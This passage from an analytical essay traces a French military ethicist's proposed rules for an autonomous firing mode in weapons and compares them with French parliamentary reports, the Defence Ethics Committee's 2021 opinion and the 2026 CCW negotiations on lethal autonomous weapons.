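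Boisboissel thought a machine might apply humanitarian law better than a soldier. If engineers can turn that law into algorithms, the machine could apply it without stress, anger, fear or a desire for revenge. He expected machines to be able to perceive danger in five years and to help commanders make decisions in ten, but he thought applying the law would take longer.

*Robots létaux autonomes*, a paper from the French foreign ministry, illustrates the argument with Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines murdered 24 civilians in November 2005 to avenge an attack on their convoy. But it also points out that emotions play a part in morality, since a soldier may hold his fire out of pity even when the rules allow him to shoot.

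Boisboissel's argument also has a problem with obedience. He makes the claim about machines while discussing the soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order. Shortly afterwards he requires total obedience from machines, citing a chapter he wrote with Guillaume Venard for the centre's 2018 volume on the necessary place of the military commander in autonomous robotic weapon systems. A machine cannot refuse unlawful orders and also obey every order. He probably meant obedience within the law, since he refers to a military "cadre normatif" (framework of norms), but he does not explain what the machine should do when an order breaks the law.

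### What had changed by 2022

By 2022 Boisboissel's partial answer was to build limits into the software. Designers would define "red lines" that the machine must never cross, including legal and ethical rules, and add safeguards to enforce them. But he also insisted that leaders' choices must always prevail over those of an AI, so it is unclear what happens when a commander orders something the software forbids.

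Some red lines are easy to write, such as a ban on firing outside a given area. Boisboissel also wanted red lines against unpredictable behaviour, which are harder to write because a designer cannot list behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Where a formal approach proved too difficult, he suggested restricting the machine to known situations in which engineers can model the decision.

He also spread responsibility more widely. In 2016 it had fallen almost entirely on the commander. Now designers had to apply a precautionary principle, allow for an operator in the loop, and ensure that someone could neutralise the machine remotely. Leaders had to train with the machine, include it in their planning from the start and define its rules of engagement. Operators, who know the situation on the ground best, had to ask before activation whether using the weapon was appropriate and an armed response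 proportionate.

Dividing duties among designers, leaders and operators is more realistic, since a captain cannot inspect the code of every weapon on board, but it also makes it easier for each group to blame another. If the designers tested the system properly, the leader set sensible limits, the operator saw no civilians, and the weapon still killed one, a court could not determine from the division of duties whom to hold responsible.

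Boisboissel later called these weapons semi-autonomous because operators control them. The new name changed little in practice, since a commander still delegated the activation of a firing mode and Boisboissel did not require a separate order for each shot. Corman and Lavernhe similarly consider "autonomy in a weapon system" a more accurate term than "autonomous weapon system".

The more important change concerns learning. In 2016 Boisboissel called it "the absolute threat" to submit a lethal decision to self-learning or deep learning, and wanted this banned absolutely. He argued that trusting a self-taught machine to make shooting decisions removes the human from them, even if an officer switches the machine on. In 2022 he asked that self-learning systems be able to explain their reasoning to operators, and that leaders supervise the learning before regular use and keep control of it over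 time. He compared such systems to his robotic lawnmower, which he trusts to mow the lawn although he does not know how it will go about it, but the way a weapon carries out its task also affects what it hits in the process.

The two positions are compatible if the 2022 conditions apply to navigation, planning and decision aids while the old prohibition still covers targeting. But Boisboissel did not repeat the prohibition, even when he discussed lethal autonomous weapons directly. His position therefore seems to have softened from a ban on learning in target selection to a demand for supervision, although he never announced the change.

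### When the enemy jams the link

Automatic shutdown ensures that no weapon keeps firing when nobody can stop it, but it also lets the enemy disable the weapon by jamming its signals. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, jamming of radio and satellite navigation is nearly total in the most dangerous zones along the Ukrainian front, so machines there need more autonomy. Boisboissel's rule would switch off autonomous fire in the conditions where it is most useful.

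If a weapon must shut down when its communications link fails, an army that loses its radios also loses its autonomous defences. Apart from backup links, Boisboissel's nearest answer to this problem is in *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, an article on how infantrymen behave alongside robots. He expected future operations to begin with a struggle for control of the air and then of the electromagnetic spectrum, without which robots, vehicles and soldiers cannot communicate. That is sensible advice for the side that wins the struggle, but it does not help a weaker army. In 2022 he no longer mentioned automatic shutdown when the link fails, and asked for remote neutralisation or, alternatively, for software that stops the machine when it recognises an unexpected and potentially dangerous situation.

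An army could instead let the mode continue until its time limit expires. The boat in the example could then fire without supervision for at most three minutes, in a sector over the open sea that the captain had already judged clear. This would break the rule that the commander can always switch the weapon off, so he would have to accept the risk before activation.

### One decision for many targets

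A captain who activates the mode judges a class of targets, and the machine determines which objects belong to it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) held that users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects, which requires that they can reasonably foresee how it will act and react. The captain can foresee this for the eight missiles in the example, and can cover them all with one judgement, because anything that meets the captain's criteria is almost certainly attacking the ship.

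On land, a person's class often does not determine whether he is a lawful target. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier who is about to surrender. Boisboissel's main answer is that the commander remains legally responsible. This gives the commander a strong reason to be careful, but he still lacks knowledge of people he has not seen. In the infantry article, Boisboissel described a different arrangement, in which the soldier identifies the target and then authorises the machine to fire. This meets the objection, but it gives up the autonomous mode by putting a person back in the loop.

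Foresight is also difficult in the situation for which Boisboissel mainly intended the mode. Lambert warned that when large numbers of autonomous attackers and defenders react to one another, feedback can amplify small disturbances until neither side controls the result. He accepted purely defensive robots if they strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities that deploy them, but he gave priority to international control of the weapons. Boisboissel's limits in time and space would contain the damage from such an interaction but would not make the interaction more predictable.

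### Leaders who trust the machine

The scheme depends on the commander using his own judgement when he switches the mode on and off. Boisboissel gave a reason to doubt this in 2022, when he wrote that leaders who feel overwhelmed will usually be inclined to trust an AI they have confidence in, because it is free of stress and can compare many options. In the infantry article he predicted that ordinary soldiers in a disorderly retreat would similarly tend to leave their protection to the robots.

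His remedies were training, clearer interfaces and a lighter workload. A fighter under stress can keep track of at most about seven things, so he wanted specialists to pilot the robots from slightly behind the line of contact. He wanted units to train with and without robots so they could manage if the machines failed. He also proposed a digital assistant to filter information for the commander, but the commander would have to trust the assistant as well.

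Training without the machine is probably the most useful of these measures, because it gives an officer some basis for disagreeing with the machine. Explanations help before activation, when the captain still has a minute to think, and afterwards, when investigators review the record, but nobody has time to read them during the 17 seconds of firing.

### Drones that learn to recognise targets

Boisboissel's 2016 rule forbids learning in both detection and the choice of target when a weapon fires by itself, which is difficult to reconcile with current equipment. Le Gleut and colleagues report that the most advanced counter-drone systems already use algorithms to help operators recognise targets, assess threats and choose a weapon. They also warn that incomplete or unrepresentative training data can cause errors in detection, classification and identification, a problem only in systems that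 have learned from examples. The systems they describe assist an operator, but one would break the rule if a commander switched it to autonomous fire.

The senators distinguish between models that stay fixed after deployment and models that go on adapting in use. Engineers can test a fixed model thoroughly, but they cannot prove that it recognises every tank, whereas they can prove a simple program correct. A model that adapts in combat may soon differ from the one they tested, and Lambert feared that such unsupervised changes could make a weapon depart from its users' aims. A rule that allowed fixed models and forbade adaptation in use would preserve part of what Boisboissel wanted in 2016, but not his requirement that the code be formally proven.

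Fixed models also go out of date. The senators estimate that in Ukraine each side takes about six weeks on average to counter the other's new technology. If every update needs a new certificate and certification takes longer than six weeks, an army must use either uncertified software or software the enemy has learned to deceive. Boisboissel asked for thorough certification but did not discuss how quickly an army would have to repeat it.

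## What reached French doctrine and diplomacy

A parliamentary report of July 2020 names Boisboissel and uses his vocabulary, which is the best evidence that the centre's work reached the French state. Later links are weaker. Some contributors to the centre's books also advised the armed forces ministry, which shows contact but not influence. Some official rules resemble Boisboissel's, but people thinking about the same weapons can easily arrive at similar rules on their own.

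### The parliamentary report of 2020

The National Assembly's defence committee set up a mission on autonomous weapons in November 2019. The mission's *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020) treated autonomy as a continuum, because the people the rapporteurs met used the word for anything from a remote-controlled drone to a machine that sets its own goals. The rapporteurs heard Thierry Berthier and reproduced a six-level scale he had published in the *Revue Défense Nationale* in May 2019.

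| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carries out remote commands | Steers, aims and fires |
| L1 | Copies the operator's movements and aim | Fires first; the machine fires only at the same target |
| L2 | Finds its own path and suggests targets | Gives a route, chooses targets and authorises fire |
| L3 | Moves by itself, recognises objects and proposes a target | Authorises fire |
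| L4 | Selects a target and fires | Can switch the machine off and take back control |
| L5 | Selects a target and fires | Can stop the machine only by destroying it |

Berthier told the rapporteurs that all military powers, and even some armed groups, had largely mastered the first three levels. The higher levels existed mainly in research demonstrators such as the American ship Sea Hunter.

Boisboissel sent a written contribution. The rapporteurs credited him with a distinction between "semi-autonomous" lethal weapons and LAWS, and used it to sort Berthier's levels, classing L2, L3 and L4 as semi-autonomous and only L5 as a LAWS. They had "hardly any doubt" about that last point. Their use of the distinction does not show that Boisboissel changed anyone's mind, since they noted that France and the other big military powers already preferred a narrow definition.

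The rapporteurs also quoted a chapter from the centre's 2015 book on drones and killer robots, in which Catherine Tessier described the continuum. Tessier worked for the aerospace research agency ONERA, not Saint-Cyr, so the centre's contribution here was to publish her. Three other people they heard, Caroline Brandao, Patrick Bezombes and Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, had also written for the centre's volumes, but their posts elsewhere would have earned them an invitation anyway.

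The scale does not fit the definition that the rapporteurs adopted. Following Jeangène Vilmer, they defined LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. An L4 machine does this whenever its supervisor leaves it running, so it meets the definition even though the scale does not count it as a LAWS. This affects how Boisboissel's autonomous shooting mode, an L4 system, is classified.

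L4 and L5 differ only in the off switch, so an enemy who jams the radio could turn one into the other mid-mission. Boisboissel's 2016 demand that a weapon stop firing when it loses its link would prevent this, but the scale has no such rule.

### The ethics committee's two categories

In January 2020 the armed forces minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee for advice on autonomous weapons. The committee's 18 members included former chiefs of the defence staff and of the Army, a neurologist and a historian. Its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) matters more for policy than the deputies' report. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the rapporteur of a later resolution told the foreign affairs committee that the government had based its doctrine on this opinion.

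The members defined a LAWS as a lethal weapon programmed so it can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it. It can also compute decisions to act without a human command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) cannot change its framework. The command must assess the situation before assigning the machine tasks, under its own responsibility, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting.

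The committee rejected LAWS mainly because they undermine command. The French constitution puts the armed forces at the disposal of the elected authorities, and a weapon that rewrites its own mission is to that extent no longer at their disposal. It also breaks the chain of command, since the order it carries out is no longer the one an officer gave. The members added that nobody could be sure such a weapon would respect humanitarian law, and that it contradicted the honour and dignity of soldiers. They wanted France to refuse to use, make or export LAWS, but to continue research, partly to defend itself against other countries' LAWS.

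The argument from command is harder to refute than the usual argument that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. Better software could overcome the usual objection, but a machine that altered its orders would still break the chain of command, even if it never hit a civilian. However, the argument from command applies only to machines that can alter their orders, which are rather unusual. The committee did not reject even these entirely, because it could not rule out exceptional cases in which a commander might accept that a weapon overrides its specifications.

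### Boisboissel's rules and the committee's

| Boisboissel, 2016 | Defence Ethics Committee, 2021 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decision-makers activate the mode | The command assigns tasks after assessing the situation; every level receives training | Close |
| They can switch it off at any time, over a link with backups | Mechanisms keep humans in control, with emergency deactivation "if necessary" | Looser |
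| They limit each activation in time and space | The command sets the target, the time and space limits and the engagement rules for each mission | Nearly the same |
| The system records every activation | The command evaluates lethal actions; qualification of the weapon must allow inspection after an incident | Same aim, but no required log |
| Only for saturating threats, hostile environments or places with limited access | No equivalent limit | Missing |
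| No self-learning in finding or distinguishing targets | Someone must specify the conditions for learning during a mission | Much looser |

The committee did mention saturating attacks and hostile environments, but as situations in which PALWS are useful. It saw possible benefits on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Unlike Boisboissel, it did not exclude cities. One of its footnotes describes the dilemma of a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. This resembles Boisboissel's example of a child with a toy gun, but the committee used it only to show how hard such situations are to program.

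The committee suggested that engineers limit a system's learning to "off-line use", so that they control the data and the changes to the system. It offered this as an example, not a prohibition. For targeting and opening fire, it wanted a risk analysis that excluded no technology in advance.

The resemblance between the two texts is weak evidence of influence. They agree most on rules that almost any army would write, that an officer must give the order and that the order must specify where and when it applies. They differ most on the two restrictions most distinctive to Boisboissel, the limited list of threats and the ban on self-learning. If the members had worked from his text, theirs would probably show some trace of these restrictions, if only a reason for rejecting them.

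By 2022 Boisboissel's views on learning and on what happens when the link fails had moved closer to the committee's. The dates make it more likely that the committee influenced him than that he influenced it, although he may have been responding to changes in the technology. The centre did use the committee's work at its 2021 and 2023 conferences.

The opinion does not mention Boisboissel or the centre. The committee's members may have read or heard him, since they met experts whom they did not name and praised the contributions of the military profession and defence think tanks in general. They cited the deputies' 2020 report for its definition, which came from Jeangène Vilmer, and not for Berthier's scale or Boisboissel's distinction. Jeangène Vilmer and Tessier, who both sat on the committee, are the clearest personal link with the centre's 2015 book.

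Neither of them needed Saint-Cyr to learn about the subject. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) wrote that scholars and non-governmental organisations had already made most, if not all, of the committee's recommendations. He also noted that the United States had distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in 2012. French officials could therefore have learned of Boisboissel's semi-autonomous category from many sources, or taken it directly from the United States.

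### Joint doctrine and the talks in Geneva

Bezombes is the most direct link with doctrine. He was deputy director of the CICDE, the joint centre that writes concepts and doctrine for all the French armed forces, and led its work on artificial intelligence and automated systems. He also wrote about vocabulary for Saint-Cyr's 2018 volume. In his case the ideas probably went from doctrine to the book, because his own office wrote the official texts on the subject.

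The joint centre recognises four kinds of system: remotely operated, supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous system carries out its mission without human intervention but cannot change its programming. If it loses its link by accident, it must keep strictly to the last orders it received, which may tell it to return or to go on standby. This rule is more permissive than the one Boisboissel proposed in 2016. A fully autonomous system is not subordinate to the chain of command, and nobody can control or deactivate it. This category is equivalent to Berthier's L5.

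There is even less evidence about the centre's influence on the Army's own doctrine. The public auditors found few links between the centre and the Army's doctrine writers, although General Baratz's part in the 2024 conference shows that the two sides met.

France put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2013. By August 2019 its delegation was asking other states not to confuse LAWS with weapons that are merely remote-controlled or automated, or that use artificial intelligence to help a person decide. In its view, a LAWS could define or alter the framework of its mission without human validation and use lethal force without any form of human control. The committee's 2021 definition closely follows this position, so French diplomacy is its most likely source.

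The officials who explained the negotiations to de Ganay and Gouttefarde came from the foreign and armed forces ministries and the French mission in Geneva, not from the research centre. A Saint-Cyr researcher may have advised the delegation informally, but no role in the negotiations has been proven.

### What the narrow definition leaves out

Critics say that France has renounced a weapon nobody wants while keeping the ones armies are buying. Bastien Lachaud, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, made a similar complaint in an annex to the 2020 report. He thought it contradictory to call for limits on LAWS while promoting military artificial intelligence. He also warned that a definition limited to weapons with the human out of the loop must not distract from serious misuse of the wider technology, and he wanted states to agree on precise "red lines".

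Jeangène Vilmer called the objection legitimate and answered it in his own name. He wrote that the committee had not intended to legitimise any category of weapon. He argued that because people hear "autonomous" as all or nothing, a debate about LAWS is about machines that do not exist, whereas the PALWS category directs attention to real ones, whose legitimacy depends on conditions. De Ganay and Gouttefarde had defended the narrow definition by arguing that a broad one would also cover the remote-controlled drones that France flew over the Sahel and automated systems that armies had used for decades.

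The reply describes the committee's motives fairly. However, Jeangène Vilmer's own examples of possible PALWS include the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, loitering munitions that circle over an area before diving at a target. These are among the weapons campaigners worry about most, and the French prohibition does not cover them. In an appendix to the opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee acknowledged that the Red Cross would call some of France's "semi-autonomous" systems autonomous, and that the difference affects how weapons already in service are classified.

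Binding conditions could make up for a narrow prohibition, but the committee's 25 guidelines are advice to a minister. Many of them recommend defining a process or specifying a condition, which leaves the difficult choice for later.

### Parliament in 2026

In 2026 the Socialist deputy Pierre Pribetich and his colleagues proposed a resolution in favour of a binding treaty. For his report on the proposal, *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026), Pribetich heard two Red Cross lawyers, two officials of the armed forces ministry, a former French negotiator and the scientific director of Thales, but nobody from Saint-Cyr.

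Pribetich called the line between LAWS and PALWS too formal and easy to get around, because states could build weapons that stay just below the threshold and switch them to a higher level of autonomy once a war began. He compared this, with reservations, to countries that stop just short of a nuclear weapon. The danger is real because a software update can remove a limit overnight. The committee had partly anticipated this by requiring technical safeguards as well as proper use, but a state that installs a safeguard can usually remove it.

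The European affairs committee adopted an amended text on 17 June asking the government to promote negotiations at the CCW conference in November and to clarify publicly its position on autonomy in lethal weapons. Constance Le Grip and other deputies had argued that France already had a structured doctrine in the committee's opinions of 2021 and 2025.

The foreign affairs committee adopted the resolution on 15 July, with no votes against. Most speakers agreed that a machine must not decide alone to kill, and several wanted to protect partial autonomy under human control. The Green deputy Jean-Louis Roumégas found French doctrine unclear on weapons whose degree of automation changes with the circumstances. Aurélien Saintoul, of La France insoumise, thought the 2025 opinion had made it less clear by recommending such flexibility. Boisboissel had proposed this kind of weapon ten years earlier,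 with an officer able to switch autonomous fire on and off, although neither deputy mentioned him.

Pribetich wanted "effective" human control, which he distinguished from merely "appropriate" control. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, a person must understand the system well enough, be able to detect its errors, have the time and means to intervene, and have the power to stop it. The time condition is the hardest to meet in a saturating attack, because a captain may have time to activate a gun but not to correct individual shots. If effective control means control over every shot, it rules out Boisboissel's mode.

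A week earlier, the Senate's defence committee had published a report with a different emphasis. Le Gleut and colleagues accepted human control but warned against constraints that ignore operational realities or leave France behind less restrictive competitors. They recommended increasingly autonomous systems for defence, especially against drones, and wanted every field of research kept open for that purpose. They also wanted doctrine updated because, they argued, lethality loses its meaning when autonomous machines fight each other.

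The senators explained that with PALWS the human is no longer necessarily in the loop but stays "on the loop" by setting the conditions of autonomy in advance. This stretches the usual meaning of the phrase, since by their definition a commander who sets the conditions and then loses contact would still be on the loop. Boisboissel's 2016 conditions would have ended autonomous fire once contact was lost.

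The Army will soon have to apply these distinctions in practice. The Pendragon project is meant to test a first robotic combat unit, combining aerial drones and ground robots, by 2027. Le Gleut and colleagues considered it necessary but too small, and proposed a programme of at least €1 billion for a complete system of robotic warfare. The centre and its cadets tried out a platoon with robots in 2022, but that trial has no visible connection to Pendragon beyond the shared subject.

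### The review conference of November 2026

The states party to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. In the July debate, the deputy Vincent Ledoux had described how states were divided. About twenty, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban, while the United States considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. France held a middle position with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. Russia and China alternated between obstruction and abstention. France's position is to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones.

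After five days and a night of negotiation, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, and Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) lists the United States and Russia among the reluctant states. A diplomat said military powers had succeeded in imposing many obstacles, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

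The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so France did not block the agreement, but this does not show how hard France pressed for a treaty or what wording it preferred.

The definition will probably matter to France as much as the instrument's legal form. The experts' working definition, which the French resolution quotes, covers any weapon that can select and engage a target without a user intervening in those tasks. Read literally, it includes a naval gun in Boisboissel's autonomous shooting mode. The French deputies added that the definition does not cover PALWS, which would exclude that gun. Other states may not have accepted that reading, and the drafters have until 2028 to settle it.
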